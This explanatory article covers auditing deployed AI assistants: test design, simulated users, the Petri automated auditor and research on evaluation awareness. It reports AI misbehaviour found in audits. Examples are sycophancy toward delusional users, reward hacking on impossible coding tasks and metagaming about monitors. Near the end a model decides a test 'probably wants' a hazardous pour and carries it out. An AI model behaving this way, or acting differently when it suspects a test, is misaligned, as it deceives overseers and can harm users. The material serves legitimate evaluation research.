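# Testing deployed AI assistants with scenarios, challenge cases and real complaints

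## What does an auditor want to know about a deployed assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in everyday language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known general-purpose assistants, and many banks, shops and airlines run narrower ones on their own websites. Each is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An audit of an assistant is a structured check of its behaviour against stated criteria. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define audits in general as systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluations, usually of compliance with a standard, a regulation or an ethical guideline. Nobody can work out a language model's answers by reading its code, so an audit of an assistant consists largely of tests, in which the auditor gives the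 assistant an input and judges the response.

### The parts of an assistant

The model is only one part of a deployed assistant. The company that runs the assistant writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally do not see. A retrieval component may search a collection of documents and add what it finds to the user's question. Tools let the model take actions outside the conversation, such as looking up a booking or issuing a payment. Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and many have filters that block or replace certain inputs and outputs. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) count nine layers, including the model, between the text a user types and the text the user reads.

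An assistant can therefore fail while its model works well. If the retrieval component fetches an outdated policy page, the model may summarise it faithfully and still give the customer a wrong answer. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe an Adobe product for marketing staff whose components come from separate teams. The researchers measure errors in each component and end to end, because a gain in one component's accuracy is hard to translate into fewer wrong answers for the customer.

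Many published tests leave most of these parts out. Researchers usually reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program exchange text with the model, because this is cheaper and easier to automate than typing into a website. Between March and May 2026, Wang's team put identical questions from nine benchmarks, or standard question sets, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website. They switched off memory and, where possible, web search. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Some gaps were much larger, with GPT-5.4 Thinking solving 94% of a set of commonsense puzzles through the API and 75% on the website, while a few gaps favored the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests hardly changed the accuracy gap, so an auditor cannot count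 on reproducing the product by giving the model the product's instructions. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and API served exactly the same model, which may explain some of the gap, but the difference affects website users whatever its cause.

A finished product can be safer or more dangerous than the same model accessed through an API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for the delusion, through the API as in the ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 showed more in the ChatGPT interface, but the difference was smaller. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, too few for precise figures, though the gap for GPT-4o was large.

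Some researchers test models through an API instead of in a shipped product because it gives them more control. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) studied housing recommendations from three models this way so that others could reproduce the results, but it can't support claims about a shipped product.

Deployed assistants can also change while an auditor is testing them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that companies update deployed systems between official releases without telling the public. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5, accessed through the API, with an earlier benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones roughly ten to one in August, but the ratio had reversed by October.

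A deployed assistant's behavior can change even when its model does not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes around the model: a lower default amount of reasoning before an answer, a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning from sessions resumed after an hour's pause, and an added instruction to write less. The API was unaffected, so an auditor testing the same models through it would have missed the decline that users of the product were complaining about. An audit result should therefore state which product was tested, when, and how the auditor accessed it, and even then it becomes outdated. For this reason, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that audits should continue after release, when users find purposes for a system that its makers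 did not foresee.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The model's developer has the most information, including the model's internal workings, the test results and, for its own products, records of conversations and complaints. A company that deploys somebody else's model, such as an airline, knows its own instructions, documents and customers but usually can't see the model's internal workings. Both audit themselves, but Verma's team point out that outsiders tend not to regard such internal audits as independent, and that companies seldom publish the results.

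External auditors may be firms under contract, researchers, civil-society organisations, journalists or public bodies. Under the European Union's AI Act, independent organisations called notified bodies examine the documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk systems, such as those for facial recognition. Journalists and consumer groups generally work without the company's cooperation. In the best-known example, which predates today's assistants, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, software that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that it was biased against defendants of colour.

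In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort an auditor's access into four levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model operates, such as the reasoning it writes before an answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values and structure. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, documentation and logs. A company can also share records of user complaints. The authors found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same public access as any customer.

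Even testing an assistant through its website takes work. The research assistants in the study by Kirgis's team copied each message into ChatGPT by hand, and Wang's team warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its website. Most people with access to the records have an interest in the result, while independent auditors mostly have to rely on the messages they can type, and this limits which questions each group can answer.

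### One test case, taken apart

Every test case has an input or situation, an expected behaviour, a grader, a rule for passing and a number of runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an assistant handling a refund for a frustrated customer. The situation is the customer, the request and the company systems the assistant can use. The expected behaviour is to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and explain the outcome clearly, all within ten turns.

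The grader is whoever or whatever decides if this happened. Ordinary code can check the database for the refund. A second language model can judge from written criteria whether the explanation was clear and the tone sympathetic, and people can check a sample of its verdicts. It matters whether the grader looks at the conversation or its result, because an assistant may write that a flight is booked when no reservation exists. The pass rule combines the checks by requiring either that all of them succeed or that their scores add up to a set threshold.

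Sometimes a recorded failure is caused by a fault in the test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Anthropic's guide recommends writing each case so that two subject experts would independently reach the same verdict, and reading the conversations behind the scores.

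The number of runs matters because the same input can get different answers. A language model usually chooses each word by a random draw among likely next words. Wang's team ran every question five times. Two runs of the same question agreed on right or wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites, but only 77.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the commonsense puzzles on the website. An auditor who asked each of those puzzles once could expect a second attempt to reverse more than a fifth of the results.

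An auditor who repeats a test must also decide what counts as a pass. One good result may be enough for a programmer who can try several suggestions, but a customer who asks about a refund gets one answer and acts on it, so every run should have to succeed. That standard is much harder to meet, since an assistant that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even if every run succeeds, there may still be a failure too rare to have appeared in that many attempts.

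### Four questions an audit may ask

*Can this failure happen?* One clear instance shows that it can, however the auditor found it. Testing alone can't rule the failure out, because the next input might cause it.

An auditor wants to know how often a failure happens in real use, which requires a sample of what users actually ask. In practice, that sample has to come from the company's records. Maharaj and colleagues draw such samples from the traffic of Adobe's assistant and have people label the answers. They treat answers that are wrong but look right to the user as the most serious errors, and aim to bring them below 5%.

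*Did the repair of a known failure work?* The auditor runs the failed input several times on the changed assistant and adds close variants, in case the repair covers only the original wording. A regression test is one that the company repeats after every later change to catch the failure if it returns. According to Anthropic's guide, a set of these tests should pass nearly always, so any drop in the pass rate is a warning.

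*Is this version better than the last?* Both versions have to be tested on the same cases under the same conditions. Adobe compares each proposed version with the current one on a collection of real queries that its development teams are not allowed to use while building. The result may not hold for other cases. For example, the instruction to write less that harmed Claude Code passed several weeks of internal tests before release. A 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests that Anthropic ran after the complaints.

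### Three ways to find the cases

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant that can read the airline's policies and look up bookings. The airline refunds an otherwise non-refundable ticket if a close relative of the passenger has died, but only if the passenger applies before the flight leaves. The assistant should state that deadline correctly and not promise refunds for later applications. An auditor can find cases to test this in three ways.

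In a scenario test, the auditor describes a user, the user's goal and the setting, then lets the conversation run, often over several turns. For example, the user could be a passenger who is due to fly on Friday and whose father died yesterday. The passenger wants to know what to do about the ticket, has never heard of the rule, and mentions the death only in the third message. A model plays the passenger, and the airline's test system holds a matching booking. The assistant passes if the passenger ends the conversation with the right deadline and no false promise.

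A challenge set is a collection of cases chosen because they are likely to make an assistant fail. For the refund rule, one case might be a single message in which a passenger whose flight left this morning says that a member of staff has already agreed to a refund and asks the assistant to confirm it. The auditor tried dozens of messages on similar assistants and kept this one because they often wrongly answered "yes". The assistant passes if it declines to confirm the refund and states the rule.

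Adverse-case sampling starts from real interactions that went wrong, found through complaints, user flags and incident reports. For example, a passenger complains to an airline that its assistant told her to fly first and claim later, and that the airline then refused her claim. The auditor finds the conversation in the records, removes her name and asks the current assistant the same questions. To pass, the assistant must give the answer she should have received.

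One such complaint led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later said that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

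If the invented airline's assistant fails all three cases, the auditor knows that it can give passengers the wrong deadline, but not how many passengers get one, because of where the cases came from. The list or pool from which an auditor draws test cases is called the sampling frame. The scenario came from situations the auditor thought of, the challenge case from messages that had already proved difficult, and the complaint from letters that reached the airline. The letters leave out passengers who believed a wrong answer and never found out it was wrong.

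A failure rate from any of these sets is a conditional failure rate, the share of failures among cases of the kind tested. Prevalence is the share of all real use in which the failure occurs. The assistant might fail most of a challenge set on refunds yet give the right deadline to nearly every passenger who asks about refunds, because few passengers phrase their questions like those in the set. It might also pass every scenario but fail often in practice if the auditor overlooked a common way of asking. To work out prevalence from a conditional failure rate, the auditor also needs to know how common each kind of case is in the airline's real conversations and how often the assistant fails on kinds the set left out.

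## How is a scenario test built and run?

A scenario test starts with a story about someone using a product. Software testers wrote such stories long before AI assistants existed. In *An Introduction to Scenario Testing* (2003), Cem Kaner recommends a story that is credible, complicated enough to exercise several parts of a program together, and easy to judge at the end. Developers of automated vehicles turned to scenarios because fatal crashes are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. Engineers therefore stage dangerous situations. They describe a situation in words, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, then as ranges of speed and distance, and finally as exact values that a simulator can reproduce. Auditors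 of assistants turn descriptions into runnable tests in much the same way.

### From uses and hazards to factors

The auditor first lists what people use the assistant for, who those people are, which rules the assistant must follow and what could go wrong. People who already do the assistant's job can help with this. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots on American election rules, and current and former election officials helped make sure the questions were ones voters really have. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each of ten states. Seven were the same everywhere, eight concerned the state's own rules, and five were leading questions built on disputed or false claims. Putting every prompt to all six chatbots in two languages produced 2,400 responses.

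The auditor then turns the list into factors, the features of a situation that might change the assistant's behaviour, and gives each factor a few levels. For the invented airline and its bereavement refunds, the result might look like this:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the passenger writes | a week before the flight | an hour before | an hour after departure | a month after |
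| Who has died | father | grandmother | cousin | friend |
| Where the death comes up | first message | third message | only if the assistant asks | only in an uploaded document |
| What the passenger has heard | nothing | the correct deadline | that claims can wait until after the trip | that staff have approved a refund |
| Booking record | complete | missing | two bookings match | made through a travel agent |

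### How much can 16 scenarios cover?

Five factors with four levels each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. If the auditor runs each one five times because answers vary, the test takes 5,120 conversations. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. They accept this because many software faults depend on one setting or a pair of settings.

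Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of levels, so the set has to cover 160 pairs of levels. Each scenario fixes one level of every factor, so it covers ten of these pairs. Sixteen scenarios are exactly enough if no pair occurs twice. The auditor can build such a set by taking all 16 combinations of the first two factors and assigning levels of the other three so that no pair repeats. At five runs per scenario, the test needs 80 conversations.

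The 16 scenarios can miss a failure that depends on three factors. There are 640 possible triples of levels, and the scenarios contain 160 of them, so a failure that needs one particular triple has a one-in-four chance of being triggered by the set. Covering every triple takes at least 64 scenarios. If a failure needs four particular levels, the chance that the 16 scenarios include that combination is one in sixteen.

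Even a pair that the set covers may go untested. In one set of 16 for the table above, only one passenger writes an hour after departure and says staff have approved a refund, and in that scenario the person who died was a friend. The airline's rule covers only close relatives, so the assistant should refuse. If it refuses because a friend doesn't qualify, the auditor doesn't find out whether it would have given in to the same claim from a passenger whose father had died.

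Pairwise coverage also doesn't help with a factor that the auditor left out of the table. De la Fuente's team included language and found that all six chatbots did worse in Spanish. Overall, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers. An auditor who wrote all the questions in English could cover every pair of levels and still miss this 16-point gap.

### Writing the brief and the pass rule

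For each chosen combination, the auditor writes a brief that describes the user, the goal, the setting, any hidden facts and the pass rule. For example, one combination might be a grandmother's death, a flight in a week, a booking through a travel agent and a belief that claims can wait until after the trip. The user is a woman who wants to know whether to cancel or fly. She mentions the death in her third message. She has the agent's reference number in an email but gives it only if the assistant asks, and the airline's test system holds a booking under that number. The assistant passes if it corrects her belief about the deadline, asks for what it needs to find the booking, and promises nothing that the airline would later refuse.

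Writing the pass rule can expose a gap in the company's policy. If the policy uses the term "close relative" without defining it, somebody has to decide whether a grandmother counts before anyone can grade the answer. It is best to settle such points before seeing any responses. Before grading the general voting questions, De la Fuente and colleagues compiled reference answers from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need.

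How strictly answers are graded can greatly change the reported failure rate. In the election test, 29% of the English answers to the general questions fell short. More than half of those gave the right core answer but left out a required step, so a voter who followed them could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. About 12% of all the answers were outdated or wrong. Grading only the core answer would have cut the reported failure rate by more than half.

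A language model first checked each of these answers against the reference, and seven analysts then graded them by hand. The analysts also regraded a sample of 300 to see how consistent their grades were. Reviewers should also check the scenario. If the passenger in the conversation gave the reference number without being asked, the assistant had an easier task than the auditor intended, and the run should not count.

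### Four ways to run a scenario

With a fixed script, the auditor writes every user message in advance. This takes little work, and two versions of an assistant can be given exactly the same input. It suits single questions like those in the election test. In longer conversations, the scripted messages soon stop fitting what the assistant says. For example, an assistant that asks for the flight date may get "thank you, and where do I apply?" in reply.

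A simulated user avoids this. The auditor gives the brief to a second model, which answers as the passenger would and withholds what the brief tells it to. Kirgis and colleagues used a simulated user in their conversations about delusional ideas. But two systems now vary from run to run. A simulated passenger may reveal a hidden fact too early, invent a new one or accept a vague answer that a real passenger would question. The auditor therefore needs more runs and has to check both sides of the conversation.

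An automated auditor has much more freedom. It starts from a short description of a behaviour to look for, creates the situation itself and changes its approach as the conversation goes on. It can produce hundreds of scenarios without anyone writing them, but much of the test's content then depends on the auditor model.

Human testers can pose as customers on the live product, with the same website, filters and account settings as everyone else. They can also notice things around the answer, such as a warning banner, but the work is slow. Meta offers no developer access comparable to the other companies', so de la Fuente's analysts typed all 400 prompts for its chatbot by hand. They used newly created accounts and software that made them appear to be in the right state, and they reset the chatbot's memory after each question. They could not be sure the reset removed everything.

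Live accounts also let testers vary the user's history. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers used a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI, first in a private browsing session and then through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every condition, the products did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. But outsiders have less control over the rest of the setting. Only the airline can put a fictitious booking into its live system, so an outside tester must buy a ticket or keep to questions that don't require one.

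### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is a widely used open-source automated auditor. Anthropic built it and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, partly so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops version 3 with a team from the UK's AI Security Institute.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short text describing what an auditor model should investigate. For example, it might be to find out whether a coding assistant will fake a result when it cannot complete a task. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, lists over 170 ready-made seeds, and users can write their own. The auditor plans a situation based on the seed, writes the system prompt for the target (the model under test), and then simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with.

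According to Anthropic's description of the original tool, the auditor can send a message, set the target's system prompt, create tools, make up the result of a tool call, write the opening of the target's reply, go back to an earlier point, or end the conversation. If the target asks to open a file, for example, there is no real file, so the auditor writes plausible contents and returns them as if they came from a real program. The target responds, and the loop repeats.

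The method takes little work because the tools are simulated, so nobody has to build a working company system for each scenario. But simulated tools also introduce errors. The auditor may contradict what it put in a file ten turns earlier, and the target may detect from the inconsistency that it is in a test, which can change its behaviour. Petri can reduce the problem by running the target inside the software that would surround it in real use.

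Rollback lets the auditor return to an earlier message and try another approach. If a polite request for a false test report fails, the auditor can go back and add a deadline or an impatient manager. This creates a conversation with several branches. In version 3.0.9, Meridian Labs changed how the judge handles these branches. Rollback makes Petri good at finding failures, but the failure rate in its audits is not the rate in ordinary conversations, because users who get a sound answer seldom go back and rewrite the question until the answer is worse.

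At the end, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores each behaviour against a rubric, by default from 1 to 10. A person can then read the highest-scoring transcripts to see whether something really went wrong.

Automated auditors can also test finished products through the screen. In *SpecOps*, Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026) used separate models to design the test, prepare the files or emails, operate the product and check the outcome. Separating these jobs helps keep the tester from taking over the task it is testing. When they asked AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, to handle a whole test of whether a coding assistant could back up some files, it started making the backup itself after the assistant failed. SpecOps found 164 real bugs in five products, and each test cost less than $0.73 and took less than eight minutes.

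### The auditor changes the score

If an automated auditor devises the situation, its abilities and instructions can affect the result. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues measured by how much. They used Petri to test coding assistants for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Two models served as auditors and two as targets. Each auditor worked with no extra material, with a real codebase to draw on, or with transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The researchers ran about 20 audits of up to 60 turns for each combination and averaged the scores from three judge models.

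For reward hacking, the average scores out of 10 were:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could thus appear to cheat almost never or nearly always, depending on who audited it and what the auditor had read. Even when the auditors had no extra material, changing the auditor moved its score from 1.7 to 4.8, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

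The increase in the last column seems to have come mainly from giving the auditors a clearer account of what they were looking for, and less from their studying the transcripts to learn the target's weaknesses. The transcripts had come with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone in a follow-up experiment, most of the increase remained. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's seed instructions for reward hacking, while the codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

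The experiment can't show which of two explanations accounts for the lower scores with a codebase. The codebase may tie the auditor to one setting and leave it less room to invent a tempting situation. It may also make the scenario more realistic, and the target may cheat less in a realistic setting. The judges rated the scenarios as more realistic in the two pairs where the score fell most. The difference matters for an audit because the first explanation means the codebase made the auditor worse at finding a real problem, while the second means it removed a problem that the artificial setting created.

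For the other two behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. OpenAI's safeguards flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, so half of the harmful-compliance comparison was lost. Any outside auditor using a commercial model may run into the same problem. The researchers advise trying several auditor models in a pilot before relying on one. An audit report should also name the auditor model and give its instructions in full, since a change in either may later raise or lower the score.

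### When people audit with AI help

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues tried to combine the auditor model's speed with human judgment. They studied 71 students at an American university, most of whom had never done such testing. Each student looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with three AI aids. About half had the aids first. One aid suggested messages to send, one read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and one drafted the report.

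With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% of messages to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse and 35 found nothing with or without help. Students also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. As a group, though, they had already tried every kind without help, so the aids only spread known approaches to more people. Some students said the suggestions had started to shape their own messages, which is a concern if the point of recruiting many people is to get different ideas.

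The aids had a less welcome effect on students' judgment. The flagging model reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns, although only 51 of the messages counted as successful attacks. When it reported one, the student recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. Students rated 43% of assisted turns as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that with the AI's help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

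Students in a twelve-minute classroom exercise have little reason to challenge a draft, and professional auditors may be more careful. Park and colleagues also introduced all three aids together, so the rise in severity ratings can't be attributed to the flagging model alone. Still, the study gives a reason to use AI to find candidate failures and to have people grade them before seeing the model's assessment. Otherwise, an audit may count that assessment twice, once as the flag and once as the human confirmation.

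### Seven chatbots on how to vote

For the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an unusually large test of AI products that voters were using. The contractor put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In each scenario, a voter in one of 63 close races types a question taken directly from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By October 20 the project had collected 151,872 answers.

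In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

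Anthropic objected that part of the test had reached Claude through the developer interface, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The objection is reasonable in principle. De la Fuente's team, which also used developer interfaces for five of its six chatbots, warns that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. A program that collects only the text of answers would not record one of Anthropic's safeguards, a banner that drew on data from the voting-information group Democracy Works.

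It is less clear that the interface explains such a high error rate. In the benchmark tests by Wang and colleagues, models were on average slightly more accurate through the developer interface than on the website, though the gap varied a lot and the questions were of a different kind. A banner also doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer below it. To find out whether the interface matters, the testers would have to ask Claude the same questions through both routes on the same days, several times each, and publish the paired results. Until then, the one-in-three figure is best read as applying to Claude through the route the contractor used, though the nonprofit's reply is some evidence that website users fared no better.

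The researchers later used the saved answers to find a failure that the test was not designed to find. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating its surveys. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the researchers then searched their collection and found 869 answers, across 15 races, that quoted the fake polls. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls. A pass rule that compared each answer with its cited source would have passed many of them.

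Questions drawn from autocomplete are probably more realistic than ones an auditor invents, but they reflect what people type into a search engine. People may tell a chatbot more about their situation or ask it different things. The error rates therefore describe only how these products answered these questions through the routes tested during these weeks. They don't show how many voters got a wrong answer, which also depends on how many asked.

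That number can change quickly while the assistant stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting in a week some time before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share at more than 5% on Election Day. The same failure rate would have affected roughly ten times as large a share of conversations that day, when voters had the least time to discover a mistake. These shares can't simply be multiplied by one in three, because they include questions about candidates and ballot measures as well as about how to vote.

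## Does an assistant behave in a test as it does with real users?

An assistant may pass a test and still fail with customers because the test conversations were unlike real ones. Test users tend to write tidy sentences, come to the point and bring manageable problems. A real passenger may type "dad died need to change flight" on a phone at the airport and then stop replying. An assistant may also behave differently in a test because something in the conversation marks it as a test. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean either a model's ability to detect that it is being tested or statements in its written reasoning that it is being tested.

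Unrealistic test conversations and models that can detect tests are overlapping problems, since an odd conversation is easier to recognise as a test, but fixing one may not fix the other. A simulated user who is too helpful inflates the score even if the model doesn't detect the test. Even a perfectly lifelike conversation about sabotaging a laboratory may be recognisable as a test, because assistants rarely receive such requests.

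### Simulated users and people

In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop customer service, a model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that role to 451 people and compared them with 31 simulated users. The 165 tasks and the assistant, built on GPT-5.2, were the same for both. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%.

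The transcripts suggest that this happens because simulated customers write differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply names and order numbers at once and seldom protested when something went wrong, so the assistant had to deal with missing information and impatience less often. It is hard to make a simulated user more human. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like their participants, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

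People also judged success differently from the benchmark, which checks whether the company's database ends in the right state. Participants counted 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successes. The benchmark has known errors, which may explain some of these disagreements. In others, the participant may have been satisfied with a wrong result, like the invented airline's passenger who leaves happy with a wrong deadline. A customer survey can't reveal such cases.

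Simulated users don't always make a test easier. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the benchmark's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the assistant had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five, so its average was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The two averages are close partly because larger errors at individual levels cancel out. With people, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where the simulation predicted none, but in only 39.0% at a level where the simulation predicted 60%. Averaged over the levels, the prediction was off by 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error comes from chance in the selection of tasks, since an assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times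 in a row about a third of the time.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than others. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average prediction error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. An auditor who relied on the simulated customer would have missed much of the worse service that AAVE speakers received.

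The largest gap comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name a relevant condition and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the full scenario, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. When simulated patients took the place of people, the figure was 60.7%, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. In a sample of 30 human conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but that would not make simulated patients leave out symptoms as real people do.

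These comparisons probably understate the difference from real use, because the human participants were also acting out a written task, and none of them was actually ill or had lost money. Checks on simulated users can also miss problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one assistant kinder feedback than its rivals. This changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but four standard sets of checks failed to detect the bias.

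### Three measures of test awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same test. *Detectability* is how often a model classifies a finished transcript as a test when asked. *Stated awareness* is how often the model under test writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. *Metagaming* is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that a model can metagame without believing it is being tested. For example, a model is metagaming if it follows a real user's instruction because a monitor might catch a violation.

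*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2026, reports all three measures for GPT-5.2. It compares real ChatGPT traffic with traditional tests and with replayed traffic, in which the model writes a new response to the earlier part of a real conversation. OpenAI uses replay mainly to forecast failure rates before a release. The researchers counted stated awareness only when the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test, which checks for behaviour the model's makers do not intend, such as deception.

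| Source of conversations | Approximate sample | Detected as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 224,000 to 300,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Public coding tasks (SWE-Bench) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
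| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI's private questions | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI's private coding tasks | 810 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised the traditional tests almost perfectly, whatever their subject. It seems to have relied on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. Replayed traffic looked like real traffic because most of each conversation was real.

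A recognisable test does not necessarily make the model think about grading. The reward-hacking tests and the mathematics questions were about equally recognisable, but the model reasoned about grading in 76% of the reward-hacking tests and 1.5% of the mathematics questions. The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole transcript and answered a direct question about it. The copy solving the mathematics problem was not asked such a question and, as far as its reasoning shows, mostly just solved the problem.

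Models may also detect tests by their layout alone. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested openly available models on prompts that included some real requests laid out like benchmark questions and some test questions written casually. Several models that had seemed able to spot tests did no better than guessing.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real ones. In every model it found one that ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real prompt over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted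 which responses did show awareness. The pattern may reflect the prompts' format rather than awareness, since the real prompts were casual chats and the test prompts came from benchmarks.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway, or it may guess wrongly what the tester wants. In one case from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, a model identified the setting as a simulated test in its reasoning and considered that refusing might be correct. It then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and carried out the hazardous pour.

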